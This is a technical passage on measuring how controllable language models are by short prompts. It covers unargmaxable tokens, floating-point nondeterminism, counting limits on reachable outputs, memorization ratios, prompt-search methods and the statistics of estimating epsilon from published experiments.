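Some targets might be unreachable under the greedy criterion, whatever the prompt. The last layer of a language model turns the feature vector x, a list of d numbers, into one logit per token. The logit of token i is w_i · x + b_i, where w_i is the token's weight vector, also of length d, and b_i is a constant called a bias, which some models omit. The vocabulary is usually far larger than d. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) gives the example of translation models with about 30,000 tokens and a d of about 1,024.

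Suppose there are four tokens, d is 2, there are no biases, and the weight vectors are (2, 0), (−1, 2), (−1, −2) and (0, 0). The fourth token's logit is always 0. The other three logits add up to 0, so at least one of them is 0 or more, and the fourth token can never be ahead of all the others. Its vector lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. In general, if a token's weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, its logit is a weighted average of theirs and can't exceed the largest of them. Grivas and colleagues call such tokens unargmaxable and credit Demeter and co-authors with discovering them in language models in 2020.

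In k-epsilon controllability, a pair with an unargmaxable target fails at every budget, so epsilon can't be lower than the share of such pairs. If an output instead counts as reached when its probability meets a threshold tau, the same pair may succeed. In the example, the fourth token's probability can rise to 1/4, so the token might count as reached with a tau of 0.2. Its probability can never exceed 1/2, because the token would then be the greedy output.

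To look for these tokens in real models, Grivas and colleagues started with a feature vector equal to each token's weight vector. If another token had a higher score, they reflected the feature vector across the boundary where the two scores are equal and tried again, up to 2,500 times. They checked the few remaining tokens with a slower exact method, which either finds a feature vector that gives the token the highest score or proves that there is none.

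None of the seven language models tested, which included GPT-2, had an unargmaxable token. Of the 143 translation models, 13 did, all from one group of 32. Nearly all of their unargmaxable tokens were single characters or fragments left over from splitting the text, and only two were recognisable word stems. The tokens that were hardest to check tended to be rare.

The problem also seems to fade as d grows. For random weights and 10,000 tokens, Grivas and colleagues expect no unargmaxable tokens once d is above about 30. They didn't test Falcon or Llama, but unargmaxable tokens probably caused few of the failures that Bhargava and colleagues found.

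A token that passes the test isn't necessarily reachable, because passing means only that some feature vector would put the token first, and possibly no ten-token prompt produces that vector. Grivas and colleagues suspected that the positions a search algorithm struggles to find might also be hard for a network to learn.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, support the general idea that the difficulty lies in training. They prove that a d of 2 is enough for a model to bring the probability of the correct next token as close as desired to the right value, however large the vocabulary. If all the weight vectors are placed on a circle, none lies inside the shape formed by the others, and a feature vector that points towards a token's weight vector ranks that token first. No token therefore has to be unargmaxable.

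They then trained a model with a d of 576 on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. A model can represent this rule perfectly at any vocabulary size, and even with 131,072 symbols, each one appeared about 300 times in training. With 16,384 symbols, a model that started from the symbol A kept writing A. With 131,072, it wrote mostly other symbols. The most obvious way to get a model to produce a target is to put the target in the prompt, but this may not work for any tokens that a real model has learned to repeat badly.

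### When greedy decoding doesn't repeat itself

The greedy criterion is simple partly because each prompt is supposed to have one output, but on real hardware this is only approximately true. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

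*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this affects language models. Servers process several users' requests in one batch, and fast software adds numbers in an order that depends on the batch's shape. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits when it runs alone than when it runs with other requests. If the top two tokens are close, the greedy output changes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab identified this batching effect in 2025 as a primary reason most model services look nondeterministic to their users.

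*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one fixed prompt through Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, first alone, then in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and then among 128 mixed requests. The batch of 8 gave a different output from token 58 onwards, while the other three batches matched the solo run. This shows that the batch alone can change a greedy output, but one prompt can't establish how often that happens.

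Numerical precision greatly affects how reproducible greedy decoding is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In the 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9%. In the 32-bit format FP32, its accuracy hardly varied.

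In the toy model, after the prompt b and the text "b", the target a leads by 0.34 to 0.33, so its logit is about 0.03 higher. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so two logits of about 20 that differ by 0.03 can round to the same value. FP32 numbers in that range are about 0.000002 apart, so a would stay ahead. Strictly, then, b → a is reachable in FP32, but in BF16 it depends on how the logits round.

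Bhargava and colleagues used single-token targets, so each success in their experiments depended on one comparison instead of dozens in a row. However, their search returns a prompt from the first length at which the target is the most likely token, by any margin, so some successes may be near ties. The threshold criterion has a similar weakness when a target's probability is very close to tau.

Checking this takes little compute compared with the search. One can run each successful prompt again, alone and in FP32, and record the gap between the target's logit and the runner-up's. If 20 of 5,000 pairs changed from success to failure, epsilon would rise by 0.004, which is noticeable next to a reported value of 0.0284. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that specially written software can make outputs identical across batches, with some overhead. Someone who measures epsilon on their own computer can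 avoid the problem by running one prompt at a time. Someone who uses a commercial service usually can't control the batch, and would have to repeat each prompt several times and decide how many successes are enough, which amounts to choosing a tau.

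## Setting the prompt budget k

Each time the model runs, it has to process every token of the prompt and keep the results in memory. A longer prompt also leaves less room in the context window for the imposed text. Bhargava and colleagues cite these demands as their reason for looking for the shortest prompts that work.

A budget also matters because many chat models will repeat a passage when a user asks them to. With unlimited length, the easiest way to get almost any target is to put it in the prompt and ask for a copy. An epsilon of 0.01 for 20-token targets at k = 1,000 might show only that the model can copy.

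### What a number of tokens leaves out

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A free choice among the |V| tokens in a vocabulary carries log2 |V| bits, so a prompt of k tokens carries at most k × log2 |V| bits. Bhargava and colleagues give vocabulary sizes for Llama and Falcon that differ slightly from those in the released models. Llama's tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) has 32,000 tokens, and Falcon-7b's configuration file lists 65,024.

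| Vocabulary | Bits per token | Bits in ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, as in the paper: 30,000 | 14.87 | 148.7 |
| Llama, released tokenizer: 32,000 | 14.97 | 149.7 |
| Falcon, as in the paper: 65,536 | 16.00 | 160.0 |
| Falcon, configuration file: 65,024 | 15.99 | 159.9 |

The rounding changes a ten-token budget by at most one bit. The two families' budgets differ by about ten bits, so Falcon has roughly 1,200 times as many possible ten-token prompts as Llama. A Llama prompt needs eleven tokens to carry as much information as ten Falcon tokens.

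This doesn't make Falcon easier to steer. Llama-7b had the lower epsilon at k = 10 (0.0136 against Falcon's 0.0284). Many different prompts probably have similar effects, so the number of bits is only an upper limit on what a person can communicate. The targets also differ, because the last token of a Wikitext string may be a whole word in one vocabulary and the end of a word in the other. Bhargava and colleagues say that the different tokenizers make it hard to compare model families.

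The same ten tokens also go further with a short imposed text than with a long one. In self-attention, the output at each position is a weighted average over the positions the model can see, with weights that add up to 1. In the proof of their theorem on self-attention, Bhargava and colleagues show that the k control tokens together receive at most this share of the weight at an imposed token:

k·e^α / (k·e^α + g)

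Here g is the total weight of the imposed tokens before scaling, and α limits how strongly any control token can attract attention. If every token attracts attention equally, the control tokens' share is k / (k + m), where m is the length of the imposed text. Ten control tokens then get 59% of the weight when the imposed text has 7 tokens, the shortest in the published experiments, and 24% when it has 31, the longest. This result covers one layer, and a full model has many layers with other operations in between. It therefore can't predict epsilon, but it is a reason to report the length of the imposed texts together with k.

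### The counting limit

A budget of k tokens allows one empty prompt, |V| prompts of one token, |V|² of two tokens, and so on. The total is

N = 1 + |V| + |V|² + … + |V|^k = (|V|^(k+1) − 1) / (|V| − 1)

With a large vocabulary, N is only slightly more than |V|^k, because the shorter prompts add very little.

Since each prompt has only one greedy output of r tokens, at most N of the |V|^r possible outputs are reachable from a given imposed text. Their share is at most

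N / |V|^r ≈ |V|^(k − r)

For k = 10 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, at most about 1 in 32,000 outputs is reachable when r = 11, and at most about one in a billion when r = 12. The three-token model from the worked example has four prompts of at most one token and nine outputs of two tokens, so at least five outputs are unreachable from each text.

If someone builds a dataset by picking 11-token targets at random from all possible sequences, epsilon at k = 10 is therefore above 0.9999 for any model with Llama's vocabulary. If r is no larger than k, the formula gives a share of 1 or more, so it sets no limit. The published experiments used one-token targets, so the formula limits them only at k = 0.

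A threshold τ loosens the limit a little. After any given prompt, the probabilities of all r-token outputs add up to 1, so at most 1/τ outputs can have a probability of τ or more. Across all N prompts, at most N/τ outputs are reachable. With τ = 0.01, the limit in the example rises from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 320. That factor of 100 equals 6.6 bits, less than half a Llama token, while τ = 1/|V| loosens the limit exactly as much as one extra control token. As τ approaches zero, the limit disappears, which fits the earlier result that every output is reachable under the sampling criterion.

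The count holds when the output is read at a fixed time. If the model may write reasoning first, and the person can stop it after any of L lengths, each prompt yields up to L outputs and the limit is L times larger.

A finite context window removes this loophole. Suppose the model conditions on at most the last K tokens. There are about |V|^K possible window contents, and under greedy decoding each leads to one continuation of K + 1 tokens. There are |V|^(K+1) sequences of that length, so the model can generate at most about one in |V| of them, however long the prompt is and whenever the person stops typing. Strict output controllability is therefore impossible for any finite window, as it is for any fixed budget. This argument assumes that the window holds only the latest tokens. The count doesn't apply under the more unusual rule in which the window moves through a long text from its beginning,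 because the unread text serves as extra memory.

All of this is elementary counting and uses nothing about how language models work. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* contains a published relative of it for soft prompts, the ones made of numerical vectors. Vectors can vary continuously, so the proof needs a further ingredient, which is that computers have limited precision. If each number in a vector lies between −R and R, and the model can't distinguish values closer together than δ, there are at most about 1 + 2R/δ distinguishable values per number. A prompt of m vectors with d numbers each then has at most

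(1 + 2R/δ)^(d·m)

distinguishable versions, and the model can write at most that many outputs. Each extra output token again divides the reachable share by |V|. But a vector can hold far more than a token. With 1,000 numbers per vector and 256 distinguishable values per number, it would hold 8,000 bits, against 15 for a Llama token. The result also covers prompts made of tokens, since those are a special case, but for them the elementary count is much tighter.

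The same paper gives a second limit, which holds for prompts of any length. It depends on the assumption that a model can't distinguish two prompts whose vectors have nearly the same distribution. This is a substantial assumption that the window argument doesn't need.

### Why the limit is loose for ordinary text

A model with N reachable outputs does best when they are the N most likely targets, so 1 − ε can't exceed the total probability of those N targets. That total is tiny for random token sequences, which are an unusual choice of target, but it may be close to 1 for ordinary text, because a small fraction of all possible sequences accounts for nearly everything people write.

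Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary text carries an average of 4 bits per token, given the words before it. There are then roughly 2^(4r) typical texts of r tokens, compared with 2^(15r) sequences in Llama's vocabulary. Ten Llama tokens hold about 150 bits, enough to distinguish the typical texts of about 37 tokens. Counting alone therefore doesn't rule out a model that could write almost any ordinary 37-token passage after a suitable ten-token prompt. It doesn't show that such a model exists either, since a real model wasn't trained to decode prompts this way.

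The experiments in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* support the general picture. The researchers froze a model's weights and adjusted one to five soft vectors to make the model write a chosen target, either a passage from an old book or random tokens. For each number of vectors, success stayed high up to a certain target length and then dropped sharply. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, the length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors, and it was greater for book passages than for random tokens.

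The simplest form of the theoretical limit allowed 8 to 20 times as many book tokens per vector as the models achieved. A refined version, which accounted for the values that the models' vectors actually take, allowed 5 to 11 times as many. Each success rate comes from only 20 targets, and the search may have missed working vectors in the failed attempts, so the true gap could be somewhat smaller. Even so, the models fall far short of the limit set by counting.

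### Prompts shorter than the text they elicit

Comparing k with r can also test whether a model has memorized a text. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) divide the length of a target by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model write it under greedy decoding. They call this the adversarial compression ratio, and in their experiments they count a training text as memorized if the ratio is above 1. They reason that if a prompt is shorter than the text it elicits, the rest must come from the model's weights.

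This is closely related to k-epsilon controllability. With an empty imposed text, the ratio is above 1 exactly when the target is reachable with a budget of r − 1 tokens, where r is the target's length. So for a collection of texts, the share that isn't memorized is an epsilon with a budget of r − 1 for each target.

*Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, compares the ratio to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that makes a computer print a given string. In this comparison, the model is the computer and the prompt is the program. The counting limit then corresponds to the standard fact that most strings have no program shorter than themselves.

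Schwarzschild and colleagues look for the shortest prompt that makes the model write a target text. They start with five random tokens and improve them with greedy coordinate gradient, a search that repeatedly swaps single tokens. If the model writes the target, they try again with one token fewer; otherwise they add five. They found high ratios of target length to prompt length for famous quotations and low ones for texts posted online after the model's training.

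Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, found an exception to the second result. Using Llama 2 13B, they found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained. The model can't have memorized that sentence, yet its ratio of target tokens to prompt tokens is 1.05.

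Counting in bits helps explain this. The prompt's 22 tokens could have been any tokens, so they carry up to 329 bits. If English has 4 bits per token, as supposed above, the 23-token target sentence carries only about 92. The prompt is one token shorter than the target but has room for more than three times the information needed to specify it. By this measure, ordinary English text is compressed only if k is below about a quarter of r. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose token counts partly because people without technical training can understand them. They also mention a stricter alternative, which requires a better compression ratio than a general compression program such as gzip achieves.

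A high ratio of output length to prompt length can also occur when the model hasn't memorized the text. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for the numbers from 1 to 1,000. The prompt is a few tokens long and the output is thousands, but the model may just be counting. For controllability, the output is reachable whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

Long targets also make the successes fragile. The code that Schwarzschild and colleagues released checks in a single pass whether each target token is the model's top choice, given the correct tokens before it. In exact arithmetic, this is the same as greedy decoding. But Cooper and colleagues found that in 11 of 16 runs, a prompt marked as successful failed when the model generated the text token by token. The search stops at the first match, so its successes are often near ties that rounding can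 reverse. Cooper and colleagues don't claim that the published ratios contain this error.

They therefore used a threshold instead for their two quotations, requiring an average probability (geometric mean) of at least 0.9 per token. For the 23-token sentence, this allows a total probability as low as 0.09.

Prompts of this kind often contain words from the target. For example, a four-token prompt for the opening line of Hamlet's soliloquy included "TOBE". If k is below r, a prompt can't contain the whole target token for token, but it can still contain part of it.

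### Budgets longer than the target

Once k exceeds r by the length of a short instruction, the prompt can contain the whole target and an instruction to repeat it. Cooper and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia entry and a 21-word instruction to repeat them exactly and add nothing. Under greedy decoding, the model did so for 70.1% of 3,000 entries from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 entries written later. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, as expected if the model was copying from the prompt and not reproducing memorized text.

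Using one fixed recipe without any search gives an epsilon of at most about 0.30 for these targets, with a budget k of 50 tokens plus the instruction. The other 30% of targets may well be reachable too, since each got only one attempt and a different wording might have worked.

A perfect copier would have an epsilon of zero at such budgets, but real models make copying errors. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* describes models that were trained to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then tested on longer ones. Accuracy was near 100% on short strings and collapsed beyond a length that varied by model. The paper connects the collapse to its limit for prompts of any length, but a failed copy shows only that one prompt doesn't work. Models that haven't learned to follow instructions may also do badly on short targets. When Bhargava and colleagues picked single target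 tokens at random from Falcon-7b's whole vocabulary, their search succeeded for only 46% of them, although a ten-token prompt has plenty of room for one token.

Prefix control makes copying harder because the imposed text comes between the request and the point where the model starts to write. The prompt has to make the model ignore that text, and a long imposed text may affect the output more than the prompt does.

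So an epsilon measured with k above r mostly reflects how well the model copies and how reliably it keeps following an instruction. That is useful to know, but it indicates little about what the model can produce from a hint. Budgets below r are more informative about this because the model has to supply part of the target itself or take it from the imposed text. If the target already appears in the imposed text, a prompt that means "repeat the last sentence" may be enough, so such pairs need separate treatment. For ordinary English, the interesting budgets are probably well below r, for the reason given above.

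With one-token targets, the only budget below r is zero, so all the published epsilons for k = 1 to 10 come from budgets at which a prompt could contain its target. A study of longer outputs could use, for example, 20-token targets and report epsilon at k = 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and at a budget large enough for a full copy. If a model does well only at that largest budget, the results show that it can copy a target but little else.

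### What the control prompt may contain

The definition allows u to be any sequence of tokens from V. In practice, the person steering the model may be able to enter only some of these sequences, and the budget should then count only those.

Bhargava and colleagues let their search choose from the whole vocabulary, so special tokens were common in its prompts, including the marker for unknown text and reserved markers labelled as domains or comments. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can use these tokens by giving the model token numbers directly. If a user of a chat service types the characters of a marker, the software may split them into several ordinary tokens.

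Even if the search excludes special tokens, it can find a prompt that no typed text produces. A tokenizer turns each text into one sequence of tokens, but several sequences can turn back into the same text. Suppose a vocabulary contains "the", "t" and "he", and the search finds that the two-token prompt "t", "he" works. This prompt reads "the", but if a user types "the", the tokenizer produces the single token "the", and the model may write something else.

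When the prompt is typed as text, the tokenizer can also merge it with adjacent text. If u ends in "plat" and the imposed text begins with "form", the tokenizer may produce "platform" as one token. Vocabularies also contain fragments of characters, such as one of the three bytes that encode a Chinese character, and a sequence with one fragment but not the others isn't valid text.

The same ambiguity affects the output. In the copying test, Cooper and colleagues compared characters instead of tokens, because the model may write a text with different tokens than the tokenizer produced for the prompt. They let the model write 55 tokens for a 50-token text, in case its tokens were shorter. The target in k-epsilon controllability is a sequence of tokens, so a model that writes the right words with different tokens would count as failing. Comparing characters is better if readers will see only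 the text.

Requiring prompts to be typeable, like banning special tokens, can only raise epsilon or leave it unchanged. The counting limit still holds, and is somewhat tighter because there are fewer prompts.

It takes little work to check how much the restrictions matter for a given set of results:

1. Turn each successful prompt, together with its imposed text, into ordinary text.
2. Run the tokenizer on that text and count the tokens that now belong to the prompt. There may be more than k.
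3. Run the model on the new sequence and see whether it still writes the target.

When a prompt fails the check, a different prompt that can be typed might still work for the same pair. Counting these pairs as failures therefore gives an upper limit on epsilon for typed prompts. Getting closer to the true value requires repeating the search for those pairs with only typeable prompts allowed.

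## Choosing test pairs and estimating epsilon

Bhargava and colleagues estimated epsilon in 2023 for three models that newer ones have since replaced. Their experiments still show how much the choice of test pairs and the quality of the search affect the estimate.

### The procedure

1. Draw n pairs at random from D.
2. Run the model on each imposed text without a prompt. If the greedy output is the target, the pair is solved at k = 0.
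3. For each unsolved pair, search for a one-token prompt that makes the model write the target.
4. Repeat the search with longer prompts up to the budget, and set aside each pair as soon as it is solved.
5. After each round, divide the number of unsolved pairs by n.

If s_j is the number of pairs solved in the round for prompts of j tokens, the estimate is

ε̂(k) = (n − s_0 − s_1 − … − s_k) / n

The hat marks an estimate. For the six pairs of the three-token model, s_0 is 2 and s_1 is 3, which gives 4/6 and 1/6, as before.

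Bhargava and colleagues ran rounds for prompts of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, setting aside pairs once they were solved. This saves computing time and keeps the estimate of epsilon from rising with k. Otherwise, a search could find a four-token prompt for some pair but no six-token prompt, which could make the estimate higher at k = 6 than at k = 4, even though epsilon cannot rise with k under the definition.

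### Searching for a prompt

The surest way to test a pair is to try every prompt. With Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this takes 32,000 model runs per pair at k = 1 and about a billion at k = 2. Bhargava and colleagues needed one to four minutes to try every one-token prompt with a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 graphics processor. At that speed, trying every two-token prompt would take three weeks to three months for one pair.

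For prompts of up to three tokens, they used a shortcut of their own called greedy back-generation. It builds the prompt backwards, starting next to the imposed text:

1. Put each token of the vocabulary in turn directly before the imposed text, and record the probability of the target.
2. Keep the token that gives the target the highest probability.
3. Put each token of the vocabulary in turn before the part already chosen, and again keep the best one.
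4. Stop when the prompt has k tokens.

This takes k × |V| runs instead of |V|^k. For three Llama tokens, that is 96,000 runs instead of about 33 trillion.

The search can miss a prompt that works because it never changes a token it has already chosen. For example, the pair a → c in the three-token model failed at k = 1. The search tries a, b and c before the imposed text and keeps c, which gives the target its highest probability, 0.45. In the next round it therefore tries only the prompts ac, bc and cc. If none of them makes c the top choice but ab would, the search misses ab because it has already fixed c as the token next to the text. It uses six runs, whereas trying all prompts of one or two tokens would use twelve and find ab.

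There is also a small mismatch, because this search maximises the target's probability while the definition requires the target to be more probable than any rival. Suppose one token raises the target's probability to 0.45 while a rival has 0.48, and another token raises it to only 0.40 but leaves every rival below 0.35. The search keeps the first token and fails, although the second one works. Bhargava and colleagues call their method optimal for one-token prompts, which is true for maximising the target's probability but not necessarily for meeting the greedy criterion.

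The remedy is to check, in every run, whether the target is the most probable token. This adds almost no computation, because each run already produces the probabilities of all tokens. With this check, a failure at k = 1 is conclusive, apart from rounding, because the search has tried every possible one-token prompt.

For prompts of four or more tokens, Bhargava and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient, a search that uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap. For each pair and prompt length, the search took about two minutes on the 7-billion-parameter models, and four to eight minutes with four processors on the 40-billion-parameter model.

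### The 2023 results on Wikitext

The three models were Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. The Wikitext strings had 8, 10, 16, 22 or 32 tokens in equal proportions, including the target at the end. Bhargava and colleagues drew 5,000 strings for each of the smaller models, but only 500 for Falcon-40b because of the computation required.

| Model | Pairs | Solved with no prompt | Unsolved at k = 10 | ε at k = 10 | Unsolved share of the pairs that needed a prompt |
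|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7b | 5,000 | 2,104 (42.08%) | 142 | 0.0284 | 4.9% |
| Llama-7b | 5,000 | 2,017 (40.34%) | 68 | 0.0136 | 2.3% |
| Falcon-40b | 500 | 219 (43.8%) | 15 | 0.030 | 5.3% |

The last column is the number of unsolved pairs divided by the number of pairs not already solved at k = 0. For Falcon-7b, that is 142 out of 2,896.

About 40% of the pairs needed no prompt. Success on those pairs depends only on how well the model predicts Wikipedia text. A model that predicted 90% of the targets correctly, and whose top choice never changed whatever the prompt, would have an epsilon of 0.10 at every budget. Nobody could steer it, yet it would have a lower epsilon than Falcon-7b at small k, because Falcon-7b starts at 0.58 when k = 0.

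A result such as "97% reachable with ten tokens" needs the value at k = 0 next to it, because the model may solve some pairs without a prompt. Dropping these pairs gives a cleaner measure of steering, but leaves each model with a different dataset, since models differ in which strings they get right. The simplest solution is to report epsilon on the full dataset at k = 0 and at every other budget tested, so that readers can work out the result with or without these pairs.

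The same issue affects the average prompt lengths. Among solved strings, the mean was 1.76 tokens for Falcon-7b, 1.83 for Llama-7b and 1.59 for Falcon-40b. These averages probably count strings that needed no prompt as zero tokens. If so, the average for Falcon-7b strings that did need a prompt was about 3.1 tokens.

Bhargava and colleagues found that epsilon rises with the number of imposed tokens, so each value in the table averages over easier short strings and harder long ones. A sample of only 32-token strings would probably have given a higher epsilon for the same models.

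### What happens with other targets

The last token of a Wikipedia string is an easy target because it fits what comes before it. Bhargava and colleagues also tested harder targets. In one experiment, they paired each of 25 Wikitext strings with the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely to come next, which made 1,875 pairs. In another, which they ran only on Falcon-7b with 616 pairs, they combined Wikitext strings with targets picked uniformly from the whole vocabulary.

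For Falcon-7b, the three datasets compare as follows:

| Targets | Pairs | Solved at k = 0 | Unsolved at k = 10 | ε at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token in Wikitext | 5,000 | 2,104 | 142 | 0.028 |
| Model's own top 75 | 1,875 | 25 | 199 | 0.106 |
| Whole vocabulary | 616 | about 0 | 330 | 0.536 |

The second and third entries for k = 0 follow from how the targets were chosen. Without a prompt, greedy decoding outputs the most likely next token for each string, so exactly one of the string's 75 targets is already solved. A target picked at random from about 65,000 tokens is almost never that token.

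The same model with the same budget has an epsilon of 0.03, 0.11 or 0.54, depending on the targets. Most of the difference remains when counting only pairs that needed a prompt, where the failure rates are 4.9%, 10.8% and about 54%. Llama-7b reached 85.5% of its top 75 targets and Falcon-40b 85.7%, against 89.4% for Falcon-7b, though Llama-7b did better than Falcon-7b on the ordinary Wikitext targets. The order may differ partly because each model has a different top 75.

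When a dataset mixes several kinds of pair, its epsilon is the average of their epsilons, weighted by each kind's share of the dataset. If 90% of the pairs were like the Wikitext ones and 10% had random targets, Falcon-7b's epsilon would be about 0.9 × 0.028 + 0.1 × 0.536 = 0.079, and about two-thirds of the failures would come from the pairs with random targets. Whoever chooses the pairs can therefore largely determine epsilon.

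One would expect unlikely targets to need longer prompts. In the 2023 version, Bhargava and colleagues compared the number of prompt tokens needed with the model's loss on the target. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the target without a prompt. The correlation was between 0.69 and 0.71 for each model. In the 2024 revision, they describe the same loss as a poor predictor of prompt length. Both accounts are defensible, because the two quantities are correlated but a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

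With random targets, the pattern is even weaker. Among the solved tokens, those the model had ranked low needed long prompts about as often as those it had ranked high. Bhargava and colleagues also report that four or fewer control tokens were enough to turn some of the least likely tokens into the most likely one. So one can't estimate epsilon from the model's probabilities without running the searches.

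The right targets depend on the question. Natural continuations suit someone who wants a model to complete passages correctly, and the top 75 suit someone who wants to choose among plausible continuations. Random tokens test how far the reachable set extends, but few people need a model to output an arbitrary token. None of the three datasets is a good match for studying forbidden outputs, because they contain only single-token targets and the relevant targets are particular sentences.

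### How many pairs are enough

Whether epsilon has a sampling error depends on how D is defined. In an intermediate version of their paper, Bhargava and colleagues defined D as a finite list of pairs and required at least a proportion 1 − ε of them to be reachable. Testing all 5,000 pairs in such a list gives an epsilon with no sampling error. If D is instead a distribution, such as "strings from Wikipedia", the 5,000 pairs are a sample, and a different sample would give a somewhat different epsilon.

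For n independent pairs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

ε̂ ± 1.96 × √(ε̂ (1 − ε̂) / n)

If one drew many samples and computed such an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the failure rate that the same search would have on all of D. The results are:

| Model | n | ε̂ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7b | 5,000 | 0.0284 | 0.024 to 0.033 |
| Llama-7b | 5,000 | 0.0136 | 0.010 to 0.017 |
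| Falcon-40b | 500 | 0.030 | 0.015 to 0.045 |

The formula is rough when there are few failures, and Falcon-40b has only 15. Wilson's method, which handles small counts better, gives an interval of 0.018 to 0.049.

Bhargava and colleagues write that the larger model, Falcon-40b, is slightly less controllable than the smaller ones, but note that they tested it on far fewer strings. Its interval contains all of Falcon-7b's, so we can't tell from these data which of the two has the lower epsilon. The gap between Llama-7b and Falcon-7b is too large to be sampling error, though the two models have different vocabularies and therefore different targets.

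The formula also gives the sample size needed for a chosen precision. Estimating an epsilon near 0.03 to within 0.005 takes about 4,500 pairs, and to within 0.001 about 112,000. If a search solves every pair in the sample, the formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width. A common rule is to use 3/n as the upper limit instead, so epsilon could still be as high as 0.006 after 500 successes in 500 pairs.

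A stricter kind of guarantee, called "probably approximately correct", limits the chance of an error above a given size. *GenCtrl* derives such guarantees for its estimates as a function of the sample size. For a simple failure rate, the standard result is Hoeffding's inequality, which says that with n pairs the chance of an error larger than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Using this inequality to guarantee an error of at most 0.005 with 95% certainty requires about 74,000 pairs. The first calculation gave only 4,500 because it relied on the true rate being close to 0.03, while Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true rate.

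These calculations all assume independent pairs, but the 1,875 pairs in the top-75 experiments come from only 25 texts. If a text is hard to steer away from, perhaps because it is long or because one continuation dominates, many of its 75 targets will fail together. The sample therefore contains less information than 1,875 pairs from separate texts would.

Statisticians correct for this with a factor called the design effect:

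1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of pairs per text, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two pairs from the same text. Bhargava and colleagues don't report ρ, but even a small correlation matters when each text appears in 75 pairs. If ρ were 0.1, which is only a guess, the factor would be 1 + 74 × 0.1 = 8.4, and the 1,875 pairs would be equivalent to about 223 independent pairs. The interval for Falcon-7b's top-75 epsilon would then widen from 0.092–0.120 to 0.066–0.147.

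Drawing 1,875 different texts and one target for each would have avoided the problem in almost the same computing time, since the search takes nearly all of that time and its length depends on the number of pairs. Using only 25 texts does have the advantage of showing how much of the top 75 is reachable from a single text.

Falcon-40b's reported top-75 success rate does not match its reported number of test pairs. Bhargava and colleagues report using 10 texts and 750 pairs for this model and reaching 85.714% of the targets. But 642 successes out of 750 would be 85.600%, and 643 would be 85.733%, so no whole number of successes gives the published figure. The figure does match 6/7, and with 750 pairs or fewer, only a multiple of seven pairs can produce it.

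The percentage fits 749 pairs, with one missing, and 525 pairs, the number from seven complete texts, equally well. One missing pair would make no difference, but a result from seven texts instead of ten would be even less certain than the description suggests. Publishing the counts of successes and pairs along with the percentages would have made this easy to settle.

### How epsilon falls as the budget grows

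On Wikitext, Falcon-7b's epsilon fell from 0.5792 at k = 0 to 0.0284 at k = 10. If every extra token had removed the same share of the remaining failures, the share left after each token would be

(0.0284 / 0.5792)^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

So each token removed about 26% on average. The same calculation gives 31% for Llama-7b and 25% for Falcon-40b.

If each added prompt token reduces epsilon by the same share, epsilon decays exponentially, ε(k) ≈ 0.579 × 0.74^k, and its logarithm falls linearly with k. Bhargava and colleagues plotted the logarithm of epsilon against k and found a roughly linear relationship in the range they studied. They call it intriguing and ask whether it holds beyond that range.

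It is tempting to extend the line. At k = 20, it gives Falcon-7b an epsilon of 0.0014, or 7 failures in 5,000, and at k = 30 fewer than one. But a small group of very hard pairs could be hidden in the data without bending the line much. Suppose that 1% of the Wikitext pairs have no working prompt of any length, and that each extra token removes 29% of the other failures. This fits the values at k = 0 and k = 10 as well as the steady fall does:

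| k | Steady fall of 26% | 1% unreachable, the rest falls by 29% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.579 | 0.579 |
| 4 | 0.173 | 0.154 |
| 6 | 0.095 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.0014 | 0.0106 |

Between k = 0 and k = 10, the two columns are close enough that both would look roughly straight on a logarithmic plot. At k = 20, they differ by a factor of more than seven.

There is good reason to expect a bend when pairs differ in difficulty, because a search solves the easy ones first. The remaining pairs are harder on average, so the share solved per token should shrink. Difficulty varies widely across the datasets. For Falcon-7b, the average share removed per token was 26% for Wikitext targets, 20% for the top 75 and 6% for random tokens. If a few Wikitext strings end in a token as hard to reach as the random ones, those strings will make up most of the failures once the easy ones are solved.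 Some targets may also have no prompt of any length that works under the greedy criterion, as with the tokens that can never be the greedy output.

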